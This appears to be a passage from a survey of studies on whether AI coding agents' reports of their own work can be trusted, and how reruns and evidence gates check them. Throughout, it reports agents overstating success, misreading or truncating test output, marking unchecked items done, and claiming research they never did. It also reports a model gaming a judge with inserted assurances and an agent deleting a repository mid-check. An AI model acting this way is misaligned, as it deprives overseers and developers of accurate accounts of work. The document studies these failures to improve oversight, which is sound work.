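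*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) compared a single overall score with feedback that also reflects results by category. The more detailed feedback led to more false winners on all four benchmarks tested, with rates of 88% to 100%, compared with 0.8% to 76% for the single score.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves, however, that if agents can be arbitrary programs, no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and reject everything else, even if the agent can't see the gate. The proof does not apply when each evaluation has a time limit and the number of proposals is finite, as in both experiments here, so a gate can be exact under those conditions, but only about the score it measures.

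Returning only a verdict seems to do little harm, so it is a sensible default when the audit is small. Hiding every test can lower success rates, because agents also use tests to find their mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta ran part of their study twice, once with the tests from earlier requests visible in the project and once with them hidden. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 had success rates four to five points higher when the tests were visible. SEAL avoids much of this loss because the agent keeps its own tests.

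## What recorded sessions and repositories show

Researchers can check every result in benchmarks and controlled experiments, but ordinary development work has no hidden tests, so studies of it rely on records such as conversations, command logs, commits and pull requests. These records rarely show whether the software worked, so researchers need some other standard for judging an agent's claims. The rates they report range from about 1% to almost 60%, largely because their standards differ.

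### What developers objected to

Developers' complaints are one standard for checking an agent's account of its work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories, looking for places where the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Most of the sessions were chat histories that developers had exported and published with a tool called SpecStory. The other 5,785 came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents. GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed episodes of pushback. A second pass discarded nearly half of them because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

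Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,600. Only breaches of explicit instructions (38%) and misread intentions (27%) were more common. In one example, a developer asked an agent to go through a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent answered that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. The developer then tried the feature and got a database error because a required column did not exist.

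Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while the share that involved inaccurate self-reporting grew. The overall decline was probably large enough that episodes of inaccurate self-reporting still became less frequent. The fitted trend is a drop of roughly 0.12 episodes per message over the period, compared with an average of 0.13 in sessions run from a code editor. For example, if episodes of all kinds halved while the share involving inaccurate self-reporting rose from 20% to 27%, episodes of inaccurate self-reporting would still fall by about a third.

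Part of the growth in share may also come from the increased use of command-line sessions later in the period. Self-reporting problems make up 27% of episodes in those sessions, compared with 20% in code editors. The share also rose within each setting, but not by a statistically significant amount.

Complaints reveal only the errors that a developer noticed and mentioned. They miss cases where the developer believed a false report or fixed the problem without comment. Unnoticed errors affect a completion rate the most, because nobody reopens the task. Fewer complaints could also mean that developers had begun to read reports less closely.

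Agents seldom raised the problem themselves. Across all types of complaint, the log shows how the episode ended in only 9% of cases. In those cases, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected 91% of the time and without prompting 3% of the time.

### Checking reports against the session's own log

Yang and colleagues instead judged agents' reports by whether the session record supported them. They also used SWE-chat, so the two studies overlap and aren't independent confirmation of each other.

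To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, they started from 1,221 of the self-reporting problems that Tang and colleagues had labelled. They kept those where the user challenged a specific claim and the agent then conceded the point. This gave them 339 claims that they could classify:

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every serious finding. The search page still asked for 100. |
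| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent cut a code checker's output down to the line saying that it had checked 236 files, then reported "All clean". The same line can appear alongside errors. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed silent audio on one component, although nothing it had observed could separate that component from several others. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent changed a list on the settings page and reported the change as made to a different part of the interface, which the user had asked about. |

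The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

Yang and colleagues class the "Done" report after 225 passing tests, described earlier, as overstated success because the agent had pushed to the wrong branch. The repair took several attempts. The agent pushed again under the branch name it expected, saw that the pull request had not changed, and only then worked out that it needed to push to the contributor's copy of the project. The "deployed and healthy" report, also described earlier, is a case of misattributed evidence because the healthy result came from the old version. A dashboard tracking passing tests and service health would have missed both problems, even though its data would have been accurate.

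Sorting out such a claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases pull the average up.

These 339 claims can't show how common the problem is, because they all came from disputes. To measure that, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and took one work report from each, for a total of 435 reports. One researcher compared every claim with the log up to that point, and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it clearly asserted more than the log established. They didn't count a claim as unfaithful merely because a test was absent. If the log couldn't settle a claim, they left it unresolved.

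By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

The 162 reports include those that miscount some files or give the wrong reason for a bug even though the task itself succeeded, so 37% is not the rate of false success. Yang and colleagues could settle 2,356 claims from 409 reports, or nearly six per report, and the accuracy figures they publish for their detector imply that about 480 of these claims, a fifth, were unfaithful. If every report had the average number of claims and the errors fell at random, almost three quarters of reports would contain an unfaithful claim. The actual figure is half that, so the errors must cluster in a minority of reports. A reviewer who finds one false claim in a report therefore has good reason to check the others.

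The sample comes from developers who agreed to publish their sessions, mostly early adopters working on public code. Results could be quite different for company projects with stricter release processes.

### Why a detector does well at this task

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims. It receives the report and the log up to that point, but not the conversation that followed. Its instructions follow the four categories. For each claim, it must compare the wording with the log and cite the evidence for its verdict.

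FaithDetector scores 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision, P, is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of unfaithful claims that it finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The detector identified unfaithful claims with 90.93% precision and 86.98% recall, for an F1 of 88.91%. Its F1 for faithful claims was 97.21%, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, was 93.06%. It found about 420 of the roughly 480 unfaithful claims and raised about 40 false alarms. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It found about 290, with almost 80 false alarms, for a macro-F1 of 80.42%.

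These results contrast with those of Advani's LLM judges, which did little better than chance at picking out false successes, but the tasks differ. Advani's judges had to guess the outcome from a record of the conversation and actions, because they did not see the final database state that the labels came from. FaithDetector only has to decide whether a log supports a statement, and annotators had settled that question from the same log. Yang and colleagues also left unresolved claims out of the scoring, so every scored claim could be settled from the detector's input.

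The model matters too. GPT-6 Astra is much newer than any of Advani's judges, and even the plain baseline did fairly well. Because the two studies use different measures, there is no way to tell how much of the contrast comes from the model rather than the easier question.

FaithDetector's high score doesn't mean that it can measure a true success rate. If an agent runs its own tests, sees them pass and reports exactly that, the claim is faithful and the detector should accept it. Yet in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where agents built features in stages, the code failed hidden tests in nearly half of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing. Comparing reports with logs can catch invented results, wrong counts and evidence from the wrong version, but not a test that checks the wrong thing.

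Even comparing a claim with a log requires judgement. One agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The file had been absent beforehand and the command succeeded, so the annotators accepted the claim, treating the file as a normal side effect. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked whether the file existed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels and the detector may share some errors, which would make the score too high.

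Yang and colleagues warn that agents rewarded for passing such a detector might learn to evade it. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a system trained to predict what an agent's tools will return, which learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. This raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate.

### How often work ends without a check

A team can also ask whether anything checked the code after the agent last changed it, a narrower question that doesn't depend on wording. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, tried to answer this from the logs of 45 GitHub Copilot sessions that one of them held between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one developer message to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes.

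Their definition of verification is broad. Any of the following counts, provided that it came after the last edit:

| Kind of check | What counts | Share of all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | Running the edited script, another script in the same folder or a notebook cell | 40.3% |
| Browser check | Opening, reading or taking a screenshot of a page after an edit | 20.5% |
| Import check | Loading the project's modules to see whether they load | 15.6% |
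| Formal test | Using a test runner, or a script with a name such as "test", "verify" or "check" | 4.5% |
| Other | Code checkers, editor warnings, build and packaging commands, and requests to a server on the same machine | 19.1% |

The prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed, so a test run with ten failures counts as verification, and so does a screenshot of a broken page. Khan and Kumar K S list this among the faults to fix.

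Even by this generous standard, the classifier found no verification in 224 of the 893 episodes, or 25.1%. The first author then looked through 30 episodes with each label and agreed with 25 of the "unverified" labels and 29 of the "verified" ones. To correct for the errors, the researchers took the share labelled unverified and kept the fraction that was right, then added the share wrongly labelled verified:

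0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234

The corrected estimate is 23.4%, with a confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. The interval is wide because the audits were small.

The agent also kept a to-do list and marked its own items as completed. Of the 322 items it marked as completed after editing something, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edits and the change of status. Timing presumably explains part of the difference between this figure and 23.4%. If an agent completes four items and then runs one check at the end, the episode counts as verified but all four items count as unproved. A dashboard that reads the status field would count all 322 items as finished, whether or not the agent had checked them.

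Harness logs also need careful reading. Of 3,548 requests to edit a file, 40 failed or never completed. A monitoring tool that records each edit when the agent requests it would list 40 changes that never happened, about 1% of the total.

An unchecked edit can also sit in a project for days before anyone builds on it. When a session read a file last written by a different session, the median gap between the write and the read was 8.8 days. By then, the developer may remember little about the edit, and the next agent has only the files and any notes the earlier agent left.

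All of this evidence comes from one developer using one product, and the same person ran the sessions and audited the labels. The logs also leave out any testing the developer did by hand, so some episodes counted as unverified may have been thoroughly checked.

### Commit messages and pull request descriptions

Many engineering metrics draw on version control instead of conversations, and the error rates there look much lower. *The drift-rate scoreboard* (2026) compares agents' commit messages with the files each commit changed. It covers 3,000 commits that carry a coding agent's name, drawn from 12 established public projects. Of these commits, 1,715 had a message specific enough to check, such as "fix the race" or "add tests". In 21 of those (1.2%), the commit's own changes did not support the message.

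Only three of the 21 messages, or 0.17% of the checkable messages, were plain over-claims, where the message described a fix but the commit changed nothing. Nine described documentation edits in words that sounded like code changes. Five mentioned tests in commits that removed more test lines than they added, which may have been the purpose of the work. In the other four, the program misread the word "test".

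The figures come from the developer of the tool that produced them, who has an interest in the subject but lists all 21 cases by type on the page and is frank about false alarms. The term "drift" could also mislead, because on the scoreboard it means a mismatch between a message and a commit at one point in time, not a gap that changes.

The rate is low mostly because the check is easy to pass. A commit labelled "fix the race" passes if it changes some code, whether or not the race is gone. The projects also have human reviewers, who might well have stopped a careless commit before it reached the main branch. Projects that remove the agent's name from their commits don't appear in the data.

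Pull request descriptions say more than commit messages and leave more room for error. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They gave each a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The file-type score drops if, for example, the description mentions tests but no test file changed. The last component compares the wording with the kind of task, such as a bug fix or a new feature. The researchers flagged the 406 descriptions (1.7%) that scored below 0.61 as highly inconsistent.

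Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand. In that sample, 74% of the score's flags were correct, and it flagged 55% of the clearly misaligned descriptions. Applying those rates to the full set gives 406 × 0.742 / 0.548, or about 550 misaligned pull requests (2.4%). The true number may be higher, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the whole range of scores. Low-scoring descriptions were therefore probably overrepresented, which would make the score look better at finding errors than it is in general.

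Gong and colleagues judged 432 pull request descriptions partly or wholly misaligned with the code. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was claiming a change that the code did not contain. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder text. GitHub Copilot had the highest rate of flagged descriptions, at 8.7%, and Devin the lowest, at 0.4%. Some of Copilot's cases may be abandoned drafts rather than false reports of finished work. Project maintainers accepted only 3.4% of Copilot's flagged pull requests, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress).

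Review seems to remove many of these cases. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest, so flagged pull requests make up 1.7% of the total but only 0.6% of those merged. A count of merged pull requests therefore includes a smaller share of flagged cases than a count of opened ones, at least where somebody reviews them.

Two other studies rate agents' descriptions more favourably, but they measure similarity of meaning, which is a much weaker property than truth. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better than human ones did (0.72 against 0.68), while their pull request summaries matched the commits slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88). *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also reports high similarity between agents' descriptions and their changes.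 But a message that claims to fix a race condition would probably score about the same whether or not the fix worked. When Gong and colleagues tried a similarity model as a detector, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8% of its alarms in the hand-labelled sample were correct.

Good presentation can also be mistaken for careful checking. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) compared 1,454 pairs of agent and human pull requests from the same projects. They looked for evidence that each change had a matching check at four levels, from the original requirement down to individual units of code. The agents' pull requests had such evidence more often at all four levels, by 3 to 13 percentage points, although the researchers had expected them to do worse. A language model judged three of the levels. The remaining level was judged by a fixed rule that used only the project's files, not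 the description. After adjusting for size, linked issues and included tests, the difference at that level could have been zero.

The measure also failed its validation. It agreed with human labels in 4% to 60% of cases, depending on the level, against a target of 80%, and the two human raters rarely agreed with each other beyond chance. The study therefore can't show whether agents or humans test more. Dautovi and Wu conclude that when a model judges checking from a pull request, it responds partly to how the author presents the work. Advani's judges similarly favored a confident tone.

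### Reconciling 1.2%, 23% and 37%

The headline rates answer different questions about different work:

| Source | Unit | Standard | Setting | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drift-rate scoreboard | Commit message with a checkable claim | The commit changed the right kind of file | 12 established projects with human review | 1.2% fail |
| Gong and colleagues | Pull request description | Its length, file types and wording suit the changes | Public projects with over 100 stars | 1.7% fail |
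| Khan and Kumar K S | Episode in which the agent edited code | Some check ran after the last edit | One developer | 23.4% fail |
| Yang and colleagues | Complete work report | No claim contradicts or goes beyond the log | Developers who publish their sessions | 37.2% fail |

A hypothetical change shows how all of these can be true together. An agent edits two source files to stop users from being logged out at random. It runs nothing afterwards, commits the work as "Fix random logouts", and reports that it solved the problem and updated all four places where the code is used. It updated only three, missing one on a page that nobody visits any more. The edit may well have stopped the logouts anyway. The commit passes on the scoreboard because its message describes a fix and source files changed. The episode is unverified under Khan and Kumar K S's rules, and the report is unfaithful under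 those of Yang and colleagues because the agent didn't update the fourth place.

Length alone would make reports fail more often than commit messages. A commit message contains about one claim, while a report in Yang and colleagues' sample contains nearly six, and one bad claim fails the whole report. The choice of projects probably widens the gap, since the scoreboard covers code in established projects with human review, whereas the session studies include work in progress that nobody else had read yet.

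The measured error rate also depends on how strictly a checker reads the claim. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) rechecked ten fixes that an agent had announced in a system they run. Six were in the file the agent had named. Of the other four, two were in a different file and one was in a different folder. The researchers had marked the last as failed but could not reproduce their reason for doing so. A reader could fairly put the error rate at 40%, or at close to zero if only the existence of the fix matters. With only ten cases, neither figure is strong evidence about other systems.

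Correcting the checker can change a rate more than most changes to an agent would. Khan and Kumar K S's first classifier put the share of unverified episodes at 42.1%, but the share fell to 25.1% as they extended the program to detect more kinds of checks. The scoreboard's rate was 5.1% before its developer fixed three faults in the program. In both cases, the agents' work was the same before and after. A team that tracks such a rate from month to month should keep the checker fixed, or recompute the earlier months whenever it changes, to avoid mistaking an improvement in the checker for an improvement in the agents.

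None of these rates can substitute for v, the share of success reports that are true. The unverified rate is the easiest to misread, because an agent that edits a line and stops without checking it may still have made a correct change. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, work that passed the agent's own tests failed the hidden checks almost as often as work overall, and a missing test may be no more informative than a passing one.

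Suppose that agents report a set of tasks as done, that 23% of these had no check after the last edit (the unverified rate), and that 92% of the checked tasks succeeded. The true success rate, v, would be 0.77 × 0.92 + 0.23, or about 94%, if all the unchecked tasks succeeded too, and about 71% if none of them did. The log isn't enough to determine where in that range v lies or to confirm the 92%, so someone has to run the work again to find out.

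## How independent re-execution works and what it has found

An independent rerun takes only the claim from the agent and gets the code, the environment and the tests from elsewhere. If the agent reruns its own work in the same folder with the same tests, a leftover file or a badly chosen test will produce the same result again, so the rerun does little to verify the claim.

### The steps of a rerun

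Suppose an agent reports that it has fixed the discount calculation in a web shop and that all 212 tests pass. A machine can't check that sentence directly, so someone first restates it as a command, an expected result and a commit (a saved version of the project with its own identifier). The command starts the test suite. The expected result is 212 tests run, no failures and an exit status of 0 (the number a program normally returns when it ends successfully).

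A script then fetches the commit from version control instead of copying the agent's folder, which may contain uncommitted changes. The script should also identify the commit to test without relying on the agent. In the "Done" case, the agent pushed to the wrong branch. Rerunning the agent's commit would have confirmed the passing tests and missed the problem, but starting from the pull request would have exposed it.

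Next, the script builds the project in a clean environment, usually a new container (an isolated space that starts from a fixed set of software). Old projects often need small repairs before they run, so a team has to decide which repairs to allow. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reran experiments from agent-written research and allowed corrections to file paths and environment settings, but no changes to the method.

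The checks should come from a place the agent can't edit, such as a protected repository, and replace any copies in the agent's commit. The test settings need the same protection, because one line in a settings file can exclude a whole folder of tests.

When the checks finish, the script saves the exit status, the number of tests that ran and the full output. The exit status alone can be misleading because agents often shorten long output by passing it to a second program, and the shell then normally returns that program's status. A failed test run can therefore return 0, which indicates success.

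The script marks the claim as confirmed if the result matches, contradicted if it differs, and not runnable if the checks gave no usable result. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on what agent harnesses should guarantee, similarly lets a gate return "I cannot tell". The person who sets up the loop declares in advance who is responsible for what, and this determines whether a failure means "I cannot tell" or that the work is wrong. For example, if the agent's own code breaks the build, the claim is contradicted, but if a package server is down, the claim is not runnable.

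Finally, the team computes its metric from these verdicts and ignores the agent's status field. Suppose 74 of 100 claims are confirmed, 14 contradicted and 12 not runnable. If the verdicts are right, between 74% and 86% of the claims hold. Dropping the 12 unrunnable claims would give 84%, but that assumes they are as likely to hold as the others, and claims about work that won't build may well be less likely to hold.

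Each of the common reporting errors has a step that removes it:

| Error | Step that removes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented result | Run the command | "All tests pass", from a session that never started a test runner |
| Misread output | Let a script record the exit status, test count and output | "All clean", from one line of a code checker's output |
| Stale version | Fetch the commit that the pull request or live service uses | "Deployed and healthy", from a check of the old version |
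| Leftover local state | Build in a clean environment | A package that the agent installed by hand and never listed |
| Selective reporting | Run a fixed list of checks and count every verdict | A report that names two passing test suites and omits a failing third |

The last step works only if someone other than the agent writes the list, because a script that rechecks only the claims in the report will never run the third test suite. Repeating a failed check until it passes can also hide a problem, so a team that does this should record the failures too. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes rules for when evidence may count towards a release, including one that prevents a passing result from masking a failure on the same claim.

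### When a run finds no tests

A test run can finish without running any tests, perhaps because the agent renamed a folder or mistyped a filter. A report that no test failed is then true only because no tests ran. Pytest, a common test runner for Python, returns a special exit status when it finds no tests, but Go's standard test command returns 0 for a package that has none. A script that checks only for 0 would therefore count the Go package as passing.

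An empty run, in which no tests execute, gives the same result whether the code is right or wrong, but it can still have a large effect on a metric. Suppose a team reruns 100 tasks, of which 70 pass their tests, 15 fail and 15 have no tests that the runner can find. If the script treats the absence of failures as success, it reports 85%. Suppose an agent then reorganises the project and moves the tests for ten of the failing tasks to a folder the runner doesn't search. The reported rate rises to 95%, although the agent fixed no bugs. If the script counts a task as passing only when its tests have run and none failed, it reports 70% in both cases.

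A sensible rule is to require an exit status of 0, no failures and at least the expected number of tests. That minimum should come from the protected test suite, because an agent that deletes 40 tests could also lower the number in its claim. Skipped tests shouldn't count towards the minimum. If the run finds too few tests because of the agent's change, the claim is contradicted. If the script searched the wrong location, the claim is not runnable until someone fixes the script.

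Checks can also lose their value gradually. *Bounded Loops* distinguishes a stale gate, which starts to reject good work because its reference data has aged, from a hollow one, which still runs but no longer constrains anything because the code around it has changed. A hollow gate is harder to notice because it doesn't prompt complaints the way a stale one does. The paper predicts that hollow gates are more common and proposes testing this by replaying a fixed set of work against each gate at successive commits to see whether it catches less over time. A team can do something similar by regularly submitting a version it knows is broken.

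### Four things that can be independent

The environment, the runner, the tests and the choice of what to check can each be independent of the agent, and each kind of independence protects against a different failure. People often call a check independent when only one of these parts is.

An independent environment excludes anything the agent left on its machine. With an independent runner, something other than the agent starts the command and records the result, so the agent can't report a run that never happened. A team can have either without the other, since an outside script could run in the agent's own folder, or an agent could start a clean container and then misreport the result.

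Independent tests matter because rerunning the agent's own tests repeats the agent's misunderstandings. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes agents that declared features complete when they had written only stubs (placeholders with little or no working code). Some of the agents' tests checked only that a program accepted a command-line option, not that the option did anything. Such a test would pass in any environment and with any runner. As the programs grew, confidence in them came to depend on tests from the original projects, manual testing, realistic workloads and repeated review. SEAL uses independent tests and also hides the audit from the agent.

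*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) divides evidence into hard and soft. Soft evidence supports a claim only if something the model wrote is correct, while hard evidence doesn't depend on this. The paper lists a rerun of a test suite as hard evidence, which seems right for the claim that the tests pass. But if the agent wrote the tests, the rerun is only soft evidence that the feature works, because it depends on those tests being correct.

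The easiest choice to overlook is probably what to check. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) describes an agent, Claude Fable 5, that planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch script included these families at only one setting. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan. The checker reported "41/41" complete and no missing output, although four planned experiments had never started. An outsider who reran the checker in a clean environment would get the same result. Only a comparison with the plan would show that 41 of the 45 planned experiments had run.

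### Reproducible builds and signed records

Software engineers worked on related problems, such as making builds reproducible, long before coding agents existed. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. An outsider can then rebuild a published program and compare the files to check that it came from its published source, without trusting the machine that built it. A match doesn't show that the source is free of bugs, since identical files have identical bugs.

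Koch describes several systems for signed build records, which document where a file came from. SLSA provenance records which builder made a file, from what inputs and with which settings. In-toto covers claims about the steps of a software supply chain, and Sigstore provides signatures that others can verify. These records make it hard to swap a file or alter its history unnoticed.

A signature proves which key signed a result and that nobody has changed the record since, but not that the result is right. If a test service signs "212 tests passed", the signature is equally valid whether the tests were demanding or trivial. And if the agent can use the signing key, it can sign a false report. Koch therefore limits what each source of evidence can establish. For example, a unit test can't establish that a human approved a release, and an inventory of a program's components can't establish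 that the program meets its requirements.

A valid record can also refer to the wrong thing. For example, a signed approval may cover last week's version of the code. Koch recommends rechecking that the approval matches the code immediately before a merge or deployment, because the code may have changed since. The proposal is a design with a reference implementation, and its effect on defects in production is still unknown.

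### Working designs

*Proof-or-Stop*, by Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), treats words such as "tested" and "done" as claims. Its harness moves a task to the next stage only if the evidence is fresh, machine-verifiable and tied to the current state of the source code, so a test result no longer counts if the code changes after the run.

Huang and colleagues tested the design on 24 tasks, many times each, and counted how often a loop amplified a problem that passed the visible checks but failed hidden ones. This happened in 31 of 1,800 runs with a simple loop and in 2 of 1,800 with the gated loop, a reduction of 1.6 percentage points (interval from 0.8 to 2.5). The relative reduction is large, but the problem was rare in this experiment even with the simple loop, and all the runs used one family of models.

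A third arrangement had the problem in 14 runs, compared with 2 for the gated loop. It used nearly as much computing power and included a reviewer, but did not make the review a condition for moving on. The difference suggests that much of the gated loop's benefit came from enforcing the review. Huang and colleagues state that "proof" in their title means evidence that satisfies the gate, not a demonstration that the program is correct.

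Other systems similarly tie evidence to a version. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) attaches each result to the state of the code that produced it, and the harness must preserve that state or certify the new one. The paper notes that this does not fix an inadequate test. *Loop Engineering* (2026) reports one case in which a deployed system's workflow stopped instead of reusing an outdated approval and test result, which shows that the mechanism can work but not how often it does.

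*HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) deals with leftover state. Its agent sets up software projects so that they can run, and early mistakes in this work often show up late. In one example, an agent successfully installed a version of Node, a program for running JavaScript, that was too new for the project. The error appeared seven commands later, when the agent tried to start the website.

HerAgent groups its setup commands into blocks, each ending with a check, and saves a snapshot after every block that passes. Once all the blocks have passed, it reruns only the saved blocks, in order, in a clean container, and accepts the setup only if this replay succeeds. The replay catches setups that worked only because of a temporary setting, a cached package, a manual change of folder, or a command that the agent ran but never saved.

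HerAgent successfully prepared 85% of projects on one benchmark, compared with 52% for an earlier system, and 70% on another, compared with 46%. These gains reflect the whole design, including its snapshots and repairs, not the replay alone. The same language model also writes the checks for each block. The replay provides an independent environment, but separate tests are still needed to determine whether the project works, and these benchmarks used them.

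*MINDFORGE* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison when turning open-source command-line programs into training tasks for coding agents. A builder agent compiled each program, wrote a build script and recorded a few commands with sample inputs. The pipeline then fetched the same fixed version of the source, rebuilt the program in a fresh environment, and ran the recorded commands on both copies. Both had to return the same exit status, normal output and error messages. If anything differed, the task went back to the builder.

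This test is easy to automate because nobody has to judge what the right output is. But it can only show that two builds behave alike on the commands the builder chose. A program that calculates tax wrongly would pass if both builds gave the same wrong answer. The test was enough for Chen and colleagues, who wanted a stable reference program, but it couldn't confirm that an agent had fixed the tax calculation.

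### When strict evidence rules block good work

*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies very strict rules for evidence. Its system gives each file and report a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. It accepts a result only if the digests, the task, the version and the sender all match. A separate reviewer then examines the exact files the agent submitted. If anything fails to match, the system does not proceed.

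They compared LoopSkill with two simpler arrangements on repairs to real projects, with 30 minutes per task. Hidden checks decided whether the code solved the task:

| | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 |
| Agent with a separate reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 |

None of the 19 LoopSkill runs reached the final stage, where the system records work as complete. A dashboard based on that record would have shown a success rate of 0% (R = 0), while the true rate was 37% (m = 0.37). Most of the evidence on self-reported metrics points to inflated figures, but a gate that rejects too much can make the reported rate too low. If the team later loosens the gate, the reported rate will jump even if the work stays the same.

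The experiment is too small to show how much the rules harm the work itself. Zhao and colleagues planned 140 runs but stopped at 60 after seeing some of the results, and they describe the study as exploratory. On the 18 tasks with a result for both LoopSkill and the agent with a reviewer, the published figures imply that the reviewed agent solved four that LoopSkill did not, while LoopSkill solved none that the reviewed agent missed. A split that uneven would happen by chance one time in eight. The 30-minute limit also counted against LoopSkill, because its extra steps used up some of that time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ordinary software should handle more of these steps, leaving the model to work on the code.

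### Better work and better metrics

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, the largest comparison of checking methods, tested 17 designs with seven coding models. Some designs told the agent at the start to check its work, some sent reminders along the way, and some reopened the task when the agent tried to finish. In the remaining four, a separate model acted as a critic. The critic started without the agent's conversation history and could run its own checks, but it could not change the work. It returned its findings to the agent, which then made revisions.

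The table gives the range of average changes in accuracy for each group, in percentage points. Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified contains repairs to real projects.

| | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Self-check at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
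| Review by a separate model | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

Review by a separate model cost 1.13 to 1.25 times as much as no added checking on Terminal-Bench, and at most 1.04 times as much on SWE-bench Verified. Designs that simply rejected the agent's first attempt to finish cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much, usually for a smaller gain. These figures are averages, and results varied by model. All seven models improved on Terminal-Bench with the design that did best there, but two of them got worse on SWE-bench Verified with the same design.

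Some critics worked only from the task's requirements, while others also used the agent's assumptions and claims. Critics who used only the requirements did slightly better on average in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, those who also used the agent's claims did 2.2 points better, a larger difference than in the other three. So the agent's account can be a useful starting point for a reviewer, though it doesn't seem to be necessary.

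These results measure how much the work improved. The accuracy figure is the share of tasks solved after the agent has responded to the critic, so it doesn't measure how often the critic's verdict or the agent's final report was right. Suppose a team's agents report 95% of tasks as done when the true rate is 60%. A critic that raises the true rate to 68% is valuable, but if the agents still report 95%, the dashboard is still 27 points too high. The team would need to rerun the finished work to discover that gap.

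The critic's runs were independent of the agent, but they also took place in the agent's live environment, where any leftover packages or settings were still present. Checking in a live environment can also damage the work. In one of the runs with instructions at the start, an agent deleted a repository to prepare for another test, which removed a script the task required. It tried to rebuild what it had deleted but failed the task, while the run without the instruction passed. Rerunning the work from a fresh copy avoids this danger.

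### Outside checks of agents' research

Some of the most detailed outside checks are of agents that do scientific research and report their work as a whole paper. Most of these checks involve comparing the paper with the code and logs, and few involve rerunning the code.

*Into the Unknown*, from Carnegie Mellon and other institutions, assessed agents' research by reading it rather than re-running it. Nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, and the scientists behind the original papers helped set the conditions the submissions had to meet. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, then answered a list of questions about each submission's paper, code and execution logs. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check.

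A single failed question was enough to fail a submission on the integrity check, but a 90% pass mark would still have failed 104 submissions. In 90 cases the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent hadn't done. The rates differed widely between models. Claude Opus 5 made false claims of completed work in 11 of its 15 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 in 2 and GPT-6 Astra in 1. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its own figure needs some caution.

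The submissions took about 14 hours each on average to produce and about 28 minutes to evaluate, which would leave little time to repeat the experiments. This kind of reading can find a number in the paper that isn't in the logs. It is less good at catching a mistake in the code that produced the logs, and it could miss a false entry if the agent had changed the logs to match. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in the same papers, notes that the judge could also mark a question as undetermined and had to point to evidence for each answer. Both make the reading easier for others to check.

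*FARS* (2026) is an automated research system that wrote 166 papers. Its reviewers also compare each manuscript with its code, logs and raw output, looking for eight kinds of integrity failure, including invented references. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a way to test such reviewers. The researchers plant false claims among an agent's real ones and ask an auditing agent with read-only access to the files to find them. Because the researchers know which claims are false, they can score the auditor without relying on another judge.

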